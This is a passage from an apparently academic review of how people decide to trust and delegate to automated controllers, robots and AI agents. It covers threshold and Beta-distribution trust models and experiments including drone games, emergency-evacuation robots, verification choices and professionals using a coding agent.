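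Patton also tested the comparison on a larger group, in a simulated warehouse. About 150 students had to dispatch trucks as they filled up, while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. Twice, they chose whether to turn on an automatic alert for full trucks, which was right on 13 of 15 trucks. Students who never used the alert trusted it less than those who used it once or twice, but those two groups did not differ in trust. Self-confidence was highest in the group that never used the alert, lower in the group that used it once, and lowest in the group that used it both times. The difference between self-confidence and trust decreased in the same order.

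These results support a comparison rule but do not put the threshold at T = S. The students' average self-confidence was about one point above their average trust on a 10-point scale, yet they chose to use the alert more than half the time. They may have accepted a less trusted aid because using it had little downside, which corresponds to a negative θ, or the two rating scales may not be comparable. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), whose study Patton reviews, likewise found that people with less trust than self-confidence did not do everything by hand. This is consistent with a logit rule but not with a sharp threshold at zero.

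Self-confidence can also be a poor guide to skill. Riley found in 1995 that it influenced the use of automation but did not accurately reflect competence. De Vries and colleagues found in 2003 that people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely than good planners to use an automatic aid. A simulation that replaces S with an operator's actual success rate will therefore make self-confidence match skill more closely than it does in real operators.

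Trust ratings may already include some comparison with the operator's own performance. Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognise a picture, see an automatic recommendation and then answer again. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, and an incorrect one lowered trust more when the first answer had been right, though this second effect was only marginal. If people judge an aid partly by whether they needed it, subtracting self-confidence from trust counts some of their own performance twice.

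*Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue University master's thesis, estimates trust and self-confidence as two linked states instead of subtracting one from the other. The model, fitted to data from 340 participants, predicts reliance from the combination of the two. It can therefore make different predictions for an operator who trusts neither the machine nor themselves and one who trusts both highly, even when T − S is the same.

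### Why past use appears in the equation

In a simple threshold model, only present trust and self-confidence matter, so two operators with the same T − S and the same θ should make the same choice, even if one has just spent an hour in manual mode and the other has not touched the controls. The term for past use allows their choices to differ.

Past use of the automatic controller might improve the predictions for several reasons. Switching takes effort, so an operator may not bother for a small advantage. An operator working by hand may also see little of what the controller can do, and so have no reason to change their mind. Or past use may reflect something nobody measured. If an operator always dislikes typing in flow rates, yesterday's use will predict today's without causing it.

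Patton's warehouse results may include such an effect. Students who did the task by hand first and then with the alert were more likely to choose the alert than those who did the reverse, although the difference between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert more obvious. But students may simply have tended to stay with the condition they had just used, since the first group chose right after a block with the alert and the second right after a block without it.

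A past-use term in a linear equation slows the operator's response to a change in trust, but it doesn't produce lasting hysteresis. For the invented operator described earlier, with p at 0.7, a bias of 0.15 and T − S held at zero, use falls from full automatic control to 85 per cent on the next trial, 58 per cent by the fifth and 51 per cent by the tenth. Starting from full manual control, it rises to 15, 42 and 49 per cent on the same trials, so use approaches 50 per cent from either starting point.

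Now suppose the operator instead takes over when T − S falls below −1 and returns to automatic control only when it rises above 1. If the difference stays at zero, the operator will remain indefinitely in whichever mode they started in. An experimenter could tell the two models apart by starting people in different modes, keeping the plant stable and checking whether their use of automatic control converges. Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* that time-series models are mainly statistical fits to data. A good fit therefore does not establish why operators stay in one mode.

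### Workload as a separate influence

A harder task can change delegation by lowering operators' self-confidence. It can also do so by making manual work more tiring, even if trust and self-confidence stay the same. In the expected-value calculation, the extra effort raises c, the burden of manual work, and so lowers the threshold for T − S. With G + L at 20, raising c from 1 to 3 moves the threshold from −0.05 to −0.15.

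Patton's review found that when an aid is always present, people generally depend on it more as their task gets harder, although a few studies suggest the opposite. Earlier experiments in which people could turn the automation on or off found no such effect. These experiments were often small, and one that Patton cites had only ten participants.

In the warehouse, Patton made the package codes harder to tell apart. The students rated their workload higher and dispatched fewer trucks on time, 57 per cent compared with 63. But they chose the alert about equally often in both conditions. Their trust and self-confidence did not change significantly either, so the comparison rule also predicts no change in use. This is evidence against workload having a strong separate effect in that task, but the increase in difficulty was modest and did not affect the job the alert helped with.

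Patton then varied the difficulty of the automated task itself. Fifty people watched ships on a screen and tried to find the one that was hunting or shadowing their own. They used an automatic aid 52 per cent of the time with five other ships and 63 per cent with twenty. The difference between those two levels was significant, but the test across all four levels was not, and each person made only two choices at each level. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so this experiment cannot separate a direct effect of workload from an effect through self-confidence.

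In a third experiment, Patton changed how difficult the ship task seemed without changing how difficult it was. Perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both influenced use of the aid. This is better evidence that workload needs its own term in a model of delegation. It also suggests that a simulation should include operators' perceived workload, because the number of ships or robots on the screen may not match how busy they feel.

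### The 70 per cent figure

Another threshold is the reliability an aid needs to improve performance. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier studies and found, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, that an aid improves performance above about 70 per cent reliability and may harm it below that. This threshold is about performance, not the operator's choice to use the aid. An operator might refuse an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time and would help, or keep using one that is right 60 per cent of the time and does harm.

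This finding does not justify setting θ to 0.7 in a model. Even as a guide to when an assistant is useful, the figure is an average over particular tasks and people, and the limit should be lower for people who would do badly without help.

Patton's ship experiment fits this. The aid highlighted the hostile ship 89 per cent of the time when there were five other ships, but only 62 per cent of the time when there were twenty. Participants correctly identified the ship and its behaviour on 43 per cent of trials with the aid and 26 per cent without it, and this benefit did not vary significantly with the number of ships. The comparison with 70 per cent is rough, because the aid sometimes highlighted several ships at once and Patton counted it as correct if the hostile ship was among them. Still, the task was so hard without help that a fairly unreliable aid was useful.

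Some people left the aid off anyway, and they were right only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who turned it on. People's accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation with whether they used it, so those who most needed help were no more likely to take it.

### From faults to trust, and from trust to use

Simulated plants are well suited to testing how faults affect trust because the experimenter decides when each fault occurs. When trust drops sharply after faults in trials 26 and 40, practice or boredom is unlikely to explain the change.

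It is harder to show that the drop in trust then causes the operator to take over. A pump fault also reduces production and gives the operator more to do, and either could prompt a switch to manual control. Chancey and colleagues, among others, have found statistically that trust helps explain the link between reliability and use, but this could be because trust changes alongside some other cause of use. Experimenters can test the effect of trust more directly by changing what people believe about the automation without changing its performance. Patton's review includes one such study, by Bowden and colleagues (2021), in which both trust and use rose with perceived reliability. Even there, people may have based their decisions directly on how reliable they expected the automation to be, and their trust ratings may have reflected the same expectation.

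The plant experiments also placed little at risk. Jieun Lee's participants received the same payment for each session whatever their score. A crash spoiled the run, but they knew it could not hurt anyone. The experiments did not vary the severity of a delegated failure, so they could not test whether θ rises with it.

The small samples in these experiments make it especially hard to estimate how widely θ varies between operators. Parasuraman and Riley had already concluded that interactions between trust, workload and risk, together with large individual differences, make the use of automation hard to predict. Half a dozen operators may be enough to show that a fault lowers trust, but simulating a population also requires an estimate of how many people would keep the pump on automatic afterwards.

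## Experiments with robots

An operator who delegates to a search robot accepts its choices about where to go as well as its skill, whereas a pump controller only has one job to do. As in the plant studies, failures in experiments with robots lower trust and change how people use the machine. These experiments give less support to a rule based on a single trust number, because people who trust a robot equally can still differ in whether they delegate to it.

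### What the robot is trying to do

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 400 people recruited online played a game with a simulated drone. Half believed that another player would steer the drone if they gave up control, and the other half believed that a robot would. Most of the analysis concerns the 200 people in the robot group.

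In the first task, the drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants said which location they preferred and which they expected the drone to choose. They then let the drone decide or gave up a few points to choose the location themselves. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks (which Xie and colleagues used as their measure of its intention) and their overall trust in it. The drones varied in both capability and willingness to take risks. After five searches, participants made similar decisions about mapping and fire-fighting, this time without seeing the results.

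Participants noticed the differences, rating the capability of the good drones at 52 out of 100 on average and that of the poor ones at 29. Their ratings of capability and intention both predicted their overall trust, so the trust rating summarised part of what they had learned, but it was not enough to predict their decisions. A model based on trust alone scored 82 points worse than the full model on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra terms. Statisticians usually consider a gap of 10 large.

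The full model includes the participant's own preference for the safer or the riskier location. Its coefficients give the chance of delegating for people who rate both their trust and the drone's capability at 50 out of 100:

| Participant's own preference | Drone seems cautious (risk rating 20) | Drone seems bold (risk rating 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer location | 83% | 56% |
| Riskier location | 51% | 75% |

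All four groups trust the drone equally, yet their chances of delegating range from about half to more than four in five. This is because taking over is more valuable to people who expect to disagree with the drone. Someone who expects it to choose the location they would have chosen gains nothing by paying to overrule it.

The trust-only model also left out participants' own preferences, so its poor fit isn't entirely due to trust being a weak predictor. But removing intention alone from the full model worsened the fit just as much, by 84 points, while removing capability worsened it by 39. The experiment did not measure self-confidence, so it does not show whether comparing trust with self-confidence would have worked better.

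Participants who believed their partner was a person reported higher trust than those who believed it was a robot, but they did not delegate significantly more often. People may use a trust scale differently for humans and machines. If so, a modeller can't apply a trust threshold estimated with human partners to machines, or the reverse.

Judgements of capability and intention also carried over to new tasks separately. Searching and mapping both required skill at photography in bad weather, and capability ratings changed by an average of 14 points between them, compared with 17 between searching and fire-fighting. Searching and fire-fighting involved the same kind of risk, and intention ratings changed by 16 points between them, compared with 22 between searching and mapping. These differences are small, but a simulation that carries a single trust value from task to task cannot produce them.

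### When the robot fails

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot unreliable during different parts of a run. The drops in reliability affected operators' trust, and also when and how often they switched between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive.

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust during the run to track how it changed. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability affected trust differently from drops in the middle or at the end. A model that uses only the robot's average reliability over the run would miss this difference.

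The 2013 experiment also tested feedback about the robot's confidence in itself. With feedback, operators switched modes more often and chose between them better, although their workload increased. Their trust did not change. A rule with a fixed threshold and a single trust number would predict no change in switching either. One explanation is that the feedback helped operators judge when to take over without changing their general opinion of the robot. A model could represent this by separating general trust from the operator's expectation for the next stretch of corridor.

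The 2012 study also found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This is surprising because a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that factors related to the robot influenced trust most. If the finding holds more widely, simulations that change an operator's trust only when the robot succeeds or fails leave out much of what determines trust.

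### Easy and hard tasks

Low trust may matter much more for some tasks than for others. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded with 97 per cent of the easy objects and 75 per cent of the hard ones, which were behind obstacles. Participants could let the robot try or interrupt it and take over with a joystick. The researchers used the choices of 33 people to estimate whether each person's trust was high or low at a given moment, and how often people relied on the robot in each state.

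| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Easy object | 100% | 97% |
| Hard object | 94% | 43% |

Losing trust hardly affected operators' reliance on the robot for easy tasks but cut it by more than half for hard ones. A threshold for trust in the particular task can explain this difference, unlike a single threshold for general trust, because an operator who has lost some faith in the robot may still expect it to pick up an easy object.

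The scoring system determines where that threshold should be. Participants gained 3 points if the robot succeeded, lost 4 if it failed and got nothing if they interrupted. If p is the probability of success, letting the robot try gains an average of 3p − 4(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above about 0.57. The robot's average success rate on hard objects was well above this, so leaving it alone would have gained an average of 1.25 points per attempt. Participants nevertheless interrupted about 18 per cent of those attempts. Some interruptions may have been wise, because participants were watching the robot and could have seen that an attempt was likely to fail.

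### Following a robot that has already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing how it behaved in an ordinary task. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" controlled by a hidden researcher to a conference room. In some cases the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. In others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

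While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette said that all of them followed it, no matter how badly it had performed before. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

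In an earlier guidance task, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. The institute also notes that people in simulation-based studies without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A threshold estimated from those studies would have wrongly predicted that many of the volunteers would leave by the door they knew.

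Several explanations could reconcile the results with a threshold. The volunteers may have lost trust but lowered their threshold because they had little time to think. They may have thought that finding a meeting room had nothing to do with finding a fire exit, especially as the robot was labelled as made for emergencies. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure. Some volunteers may also not have believed that a university experiment would put them in danger, in which case following the robot required little trust. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the decision to follow the robot alone. In any case, it is risky to assume that a threshold measured in calm conditions will apply in an emergency.

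### Inferring trust from interventions

Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) keeps a running estimate of the operator's trust, which it treats as a hidden quantity. The model uses the robot's performance to estimate how trust is likely to have changed, and the operator's interventions to estimate its likely current level. It assigns a probability to each possible level of trust, so it also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

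The reasoning is easiest to follow with only two levels of trust, high and low. Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates for hard objects can supply the numbers. At the start, the probability that trust is high is 0.82. An operator with high trust interrupts 6 per cent of hard attempts, and one with low trust interrupts 57 per cent. If the operator interrupts, Bayes' rule gives

probability of high trust = (0.82 × 0.06) ÷ (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57) = 0.32

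If the operator lets the robot try, the same calculation raises the probability to 0.91. Now suppose the attempt fails. High trust survives a failure on a hard object with probability 0.67, while low trust becomes high with probability 0.12. The new estimate is

0.91 × 0.67 + 0.09 × 0.12 = 0.62

The robot then uses 0.62 as the starting point for the next attempt. In this example, an interruption lowers the estimate much more than a failure does.

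When trust is estimated from behaviour, as it is here, an operator who interrupts because the gripper is about to hit a shelf can be mistaken for one who has lost faith in the robot. Comparing the estimates with trust ratings can show whether this is a serious problem. Mangalindan and colleagues found that their estimates, which used only behaviour, rose with the ratings. However, no participant gave a rating below 3 on the scale from 0 to 10, so the comparison provides little evidence about very low trust. The estimates for low trust are also the least certain. The 43 per cent figure for reliance on hard objects has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

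Even an imperfect estimate of trust may help the robot. In a second experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues had the robot ask for help with hard objects unless it estimated the probability of high trust to be above 0.73. With 18 new participants, the median score was 84, compared with 69 when the robot never asked for help. The researchers did not test a robot that asked equally often without considering trust, so some of the improvement may have come simply from asking.

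Designers can also use such an estimate to reverse the usual relationship, in which operators take more manual control when they trust a robot less. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) describes a trust model based partly on OPTIMo and used in simulations of robots travelling among obstacles. The robots planned safe routes by themselves. Once the estimated trust was high enough, a robot could suggest a shorter but riskier path and ask the human to plan it. Manual planning increased with trust because its purpose was to take advantage of a good robot rather than to correct a bad one.

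### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate trust without using interventions. Their model needs only the robot's record and some trust ratings to fit it to the person. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine the shape of the curve: α grows with good experience and β with bad. The estimate of trust is the average of the distribution:

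T = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different weight to β. Guo and Yang use 20 for a success and 50 for a failure in one illustration. Suppose an operator starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so trust is 0.60, and the robot succeeds twice, fails once and succeeds twice more:

1. The first success raises α to 80, and trust becomes 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67.
2. The second success raises α to 100, and trust becomes 100 ÷ 140 = 0.71.
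3. The failure raises β to 90, and trust falls to 100 ÷ 190 = 0.53.
4. The next success raises α to 120, and trust recovers to 120 ÷ 210 = 0.57.
5. The last success raises α to 140, and trust reaches 140 ÷ 230 = 0.61.

Four successes and one failure have left trust almost where it started. If the robot continues to succeed 80 per cent of the time, trust will settle at

(0.8 × 20) ÷ (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50) = 0.62

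The rational threshold in the earlier floor-search example was 0.75, and a robot with an 80 per cent success rate exceeds it. But a simulated operator's trust would never settle above 0.62 with these weights, so the operator would keep doing the work by hand. That might be realistic undertrust, or it might only reflect the difference between a trust scale and a probability.

The final value depends on the numbers of successes and failures but not on their order. The path to that value does depend on the order, as the same five outcomes show:

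| Position of the failure | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Last | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

An operator with a threshold of 0.55 would want manual control after three of the five outcomes if the failure came first, after one if it came third, and after none if it came last. This difference could be permanent if operators learn nothing about the robot while they drive it by hand, because an operator who saw an early failure would stop delegating with trust at 0.40 and never see the successes that would have restored it.

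In the model, trust also becomes harder to change as the operator gains experience. After 80 successes and 20 failures, another failure would lower this operator's trust by only about 0.01. If the robot then broke down completely, it would have to fail 13 times in a row before trust fell below 0.5, and few real operators would wait that long. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the robot's ability never changes, so their rule would need changes before a modeller could use it to study how people respond when a reliable robot breaks.

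Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people, who had controlled four simulated drones while checking their images for threats. The drones' detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. For each person, the model used the first ten ratings and then every tenth one to predict the rest. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

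This is a good result for the Beta model but an unfair test of OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang removed the interventions that OPTIMo normally uses. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as predicting that trust will stay at the last reported rating. More broadly, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues say that most models of trust in robots fit only one kind of task and that researchers have no common scale for comparing the models' accuracy.

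Later models extend the Beta rule. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates trust throughout a task instead of waiting until the task succeeds or fails. *TIP* (2023) applies the rule to teams, where people also learn from their teammates' trust in a robot. It still assumes that each person can express trust as a single value. In Xie and colleagues' game, a teammate could not have told from such a value whether the drone lacked skill or took too many risks.

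### People who do not fit the model

Guo and Yang's model predicted most participants' trust well. They sorted people into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in response to the robot's performance, and it gradually stabilized, as the model assumes. The trust of "oscillators" rose and fell a great deal, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust.

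Dekarske, Kong and Joshi report in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) that Bhat and colleagues used the same three types in a 2022 study, in which a simulated robot helped people identify risks in buildings. The types seem useful beyond the drone task, but they may not reflect natural divisions between people. Guo and Yang sorted participants partly by how badly the model predicted them, so an oscillator might be someone who follows a different rule, such as paying attention only to the last two or three outcomes.

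Making the robot more reliable will persuade a Bayesian decision maker to delegate but may have no effect on a disbeliever. An oscillator near the threshold will keep changing modes even if the robot's performance is steady. A simulated population of only Bayesian decision makers will therefore respond to improvements in the robot more strongly and smoothly than a real population.

### Whether the order of performance matters

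The Beta model's prediction that the order of successes and failures does not affect final trust can be tested. In the time-series models from the plant experiments, trust inertia makes the effect of old events fade, so a recent failure matters more than an early one. According to Yanco's summary, early failures affect trust differently from later ones, and a simple average or a count of outcomes would not capture that difference.

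In an online experiment with 80 people, Dekarske and colleagues varied the order in which participants encountered different levels of capability in an autonomous searcher. In each of 63 trials, participants had 20 seconds to look for unusual circles in a hidden grid while the searcher did the same. The searcher reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the unusual circles it found. This percentage varied from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for the other. Participants rated their trust after each trial.

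Both groups gave more capable searchers higher trust ratings, but capability explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. Adding information about what people had experienced in earlier trials reduced the error in predicting their current trust from 0.097 to 0.067 in the group with rapid changes and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the other group.

This is limited evidence about the effect of order. Everyone in a group saw the same sequence, so the model could have learned that sequence as well as how people update trust. When Dekarske and colleagues applied each group's model to the other group, one performed only slightly better than a model that ignored time, and the other did worse. Participants also never chose between searching by hand and delegating. The experiment supports including past experience in a model of trust, but it does not show how much a change in order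 would alter delegation.

A more direct test would give people the same successes and failures in different orders, then compare their trust and choices at the end. The Beta model predicts equal trust, while a model with fading memory predicts lower trust after recent failures. Researchers would have to show every participant all the outcomes, including those from periods of manual control, or the groups would no longer have the same experience.

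### What short sessions leave out

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. Xie and colleagues used a half-hour survey. Guo and Yang's data came from sessions of about an hour, and they warn that trust may develop differently over longer periods. A rescue worker might use the same robot for months, learn its habits and hear about failures that happened to other teams. A software update could also change the robot's abilities overnight, making much of that experience out of date.

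Simulated robots also let researchers show participants the results quickly and clearly. Participants in the grocery task saw at once whether the robot had dropped an object. After a real search, a team may learn only hours later, or never, that the robot missed someone. The update rules require an outcome, so researchers can learn little from them about how trust changes while the operator waits for one.

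As in the plant experiments, participants had little at stake. A participant who loses 4 points can try again, whereas a rescue worker may have to explain why they left a dangerous floor to a robot. That responsibility could make operators more cautious about delegating, or more willing to delegate if they expect others to blame the robot for a failure.

Excluding participants to improve data quality can also remove relevant behaviour. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six people from their first experiment for reasons including inattention, constantly checking their phones and failing to follow basic instructions. The exclusions made sense for estimating how attentive supervisors respond to a robot. But people who supervise a reliable robot all day may also stop watching it, and a model fitted only to attentive participants will underestimate how often such supervisors miss a failure.

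## Experiments and surveys with AI agents

A software agent can analyse a dataset, plan a trip or send an email without step-by-step commands. Its operator can often verify the work before using it, a separate choice that few of the pump and robot experiments offered. Several studies from 2026 examine verification, office work done with agents, and tasks that people would rather do themselves. Some record what people do, but most rely on what people say they would do or would like, which does not always match their behaviour.

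### Reject, verify or delegate

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati gave 56 engineering students in Milan all three options. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after a person held a blanket. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI system. Some answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others were the correct answers from the dataset.

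After each answer, the students rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They also said what they would do if they needed a summary of a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully. Over 392 trials, they chose verification 58.7 per cent of the time, rejection 29.1 per cent and full delegation 12.2 per cent. The published counts give these shares at each level of trust:

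| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 51 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Students who trusted the system more were more willing to use it, but even at the highest trust rating most would still have checked its work. Students kept control, by rejecting or verifying, in 79.3 per cent of the trials with a rating of 3 or 4. They delegated fully in only three trials with a lower rating. In this sample, high trust was nearly necessary for full delegation but far from sufficient.

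### Two cut-points, and people who differ

To analyse the choices, Chiatti and colleagues used an ordered logit model, which is itself a threshold model with two cut-points. It gives each student a score on each trial:

score = 2.71 × (trust now − usual trust) + 4.39 × usual trust + personal term + other terms

Usual trust is the student's average over the seven trials. The score then determines two probabilities:

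probability of verifying or delegating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score − 11.44)))

probability of delegating fully = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score − 19.90)))

The coefficient of 2.71 corresponds to an odds ratio of 14.97 (95 per cent confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high.

Some further arithmetic, which the paper does not include, converts the model into trust thresholds. Dividing the distance between the cut-points by the trust coefficient gives

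(19.90 − 11.44) ÷ 2.71 = 3.1 trust points

A student who has an even chance of using the system at a trust rating of 1 would need a rating of 4.1, just above the scale's maximum, for an even chance of delegating fully. In the model, this gap explains why verification is so common at high trust.

Each student's thresholds are fairly sharp. A student whose trust is one point above a threshold makes the stronger choice 94 per cent of the time, because the decisiveness k is 2.71 per trust point (about 10.8 if trust runs from 0 to 1).

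The thresholds differ widely between students. The personal term has a standard deviation of 4.37, equivalent to 1.6 trust points, while the trust ratings themselves have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. Suppose two students have the same usual trust and give the same rating now, but one is a standard deviation more willing to delegate than average and the other a standard deviation less. When the willing student has an even chance of delegating fully, the reluctant one has only a 43 per cent chance of using the system at all. A simulation that gives everyone the same θ and varies only their trust would leave out the larger source of variation in this sample.

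These personal thresholds come from only seven choices each, and they may partly reflect how people use a rating scale. The model also moves both of a student's thresholds up or down together, so it cannot represent someone who never checks anything and either does a task or hands it over.

Thresholds may also shift during a session. The odds of a stronger choice rose by a factor of 1.22 with each successive video, although trust showed no such trend. By the seventh video, the increase was equivalent to lowering both thresholds by about 0.4 trust points. Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, since the students may have been learning, growing comfortable with the system or getting tired.

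The main limitation is that the students only stated what they intended to do. Their choice did not affect the next trial, and those who chose to check did not have to do so. In the earlier expected-value calculation, the range in which checking is best widens as checking takes less time or effort. The 3.1-point distance might therefore shrink if students had to spend ten minutes on each check. The students were also young, technically trained and used to AI, so their thresholds may not apply to other operators.

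### Choices with money attached

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 adults in the United States faced ten trials of each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. On every trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and they could not check its answer first. A bonus depended on performance. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

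Before each choice, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right and how confident they were in themselves. After every trial, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, whichever option they chose. This feedback avoids a problem that can arise with robots, where an operator who takes over may stop learning what the machine can do.

Participants' ratings of their belief in the AI and of their self-confidence both predicted delegation. On 0-to-1 scales, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence. One passage in the paper's introduction states that self-confidence did not matter once belief was in the model, but the results show that it did. If people delegate by comparing trust with self-confidence, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Their sizes differ by 0.38, which could easily be due to chance given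 standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34. The result is compatible with the comparison rule, though it does not rule out a moderate difference. This is one of the more direct tests of that rule, because participants rated the AI and themselves separately and then made a choice that affected their pay.

Delegation rose only gradually around the threshold. A participant with a 50 per cent chance of delegating when they thought the AI was 30 per cent likely to be right would have only a 76 per cent chance when they thought it was 90 per cent likely. In a statistical model that left out self-confidence, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for pictures as for grammar when participants had the same belief in the AI's accuracy. They may have felt less able to answer the picture questions, or had another reason to keep the grammar task.

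Participants also changed their minds slowly, which is another form of trust inertia. At the start of each task, Biswas and colleagues asked them how a single right or wrong answer would change their belief. The researchers used these replies to calculate how far each belief should move under Bayes' rule, and found that it moved about half as far.

The evidence that beliefs carry over from one task to the next is more mixed. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. But some people may be optimistic about AI in every task, and the relationship nearly disappeared when Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves. However, that comparison uses only two observations per person, and it tends to understate carry-over because the belief at the start of the second task helps determine the belief at its end.

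Because the tasks came in random order, carry-over between them can be estimated more cleanly by using the AI's accuracy in the previous task instead of people's beliefs about it. In that model, each extra 10 points of accuracy raised the next starting belief by about 0.9 points, so following the 90 per cent task instead of the 30 per cent one would add roughly 5 points. People seem to carry some trust from one task to the next, but a simulation in which operators carry over all of it would overstate the effect.

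### Misjudging one's own ability

People who compare the AI with themselves will still delegate badly if they misjudge their own ability. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found this problem in a study of classification tasks, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. Joint performance improved when the AI decided which cases to pass to a person, but not when people decided which cases to pass to the AI. The participants were not averse to the AI and followed a sensible strategy, but they could not tell which cases they were likely to get right.

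The earlier evidence that self-confidence is a poor guide to skill suggests that operators may reject assistants that are more accurate than they are. Suppose an operator succeeds 60 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 80 per cent. If manual work takes no effort, they will turn down an assistant that they correctly judge to be right 75 per cent of the time. Better information about the assistant will not help, because the operator's mistake is about their own skill.

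### What professionals said and what they did

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company use a coding agent on a task from a real hiring test. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

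The dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction, so its high accuracy was meaningless. As a result, a participant's notebook could be complete and polished but badly wrong.

Before the session, participants answered questions about their trust in AI for such work. They also rated how involved they usually stay on a scale from 1 (leaving everything to the agent) to 5 (full human involvement). The researchers then used recordings of the session to rate each person's actual involvement on the same scale.

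The 12 participants with less data-science expertise said they would be more involved than they were, by an average of 1.1 points. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it. The eight experts understated theirs by an average of 0.1 points. The question was about people's usual work, so some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar task. Still, the gap suggests that people's intention to stay in control is not a reliable predictor of how involved they will be.

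Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the notebook but understood less of it. Their observed involvement had a correlation of −0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with understanding. Trust in the agent had no clear relationship with the completeness or validity of the work, but it correlated with confidence in the result (0.68) and satisfaction with using AI (0.53).

Verification also missed errors in practice. Ma and colleagues classed nine participants' reviews as superficial, and only four participants, all experts, gave the agent critical guidance during review. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had the circular error, and none of the participants who produced them noticed it. In a separate exercise without AI, no participant noticed that the written interpretation of an analysis ignored its near-zero results. If these participants had answered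 the Milan students' question, many might sincerely have chosen "use with verification". A simulation should therefore include a realistic chance that verification misses errors, and that chance should probably depend on the operator's expertise.

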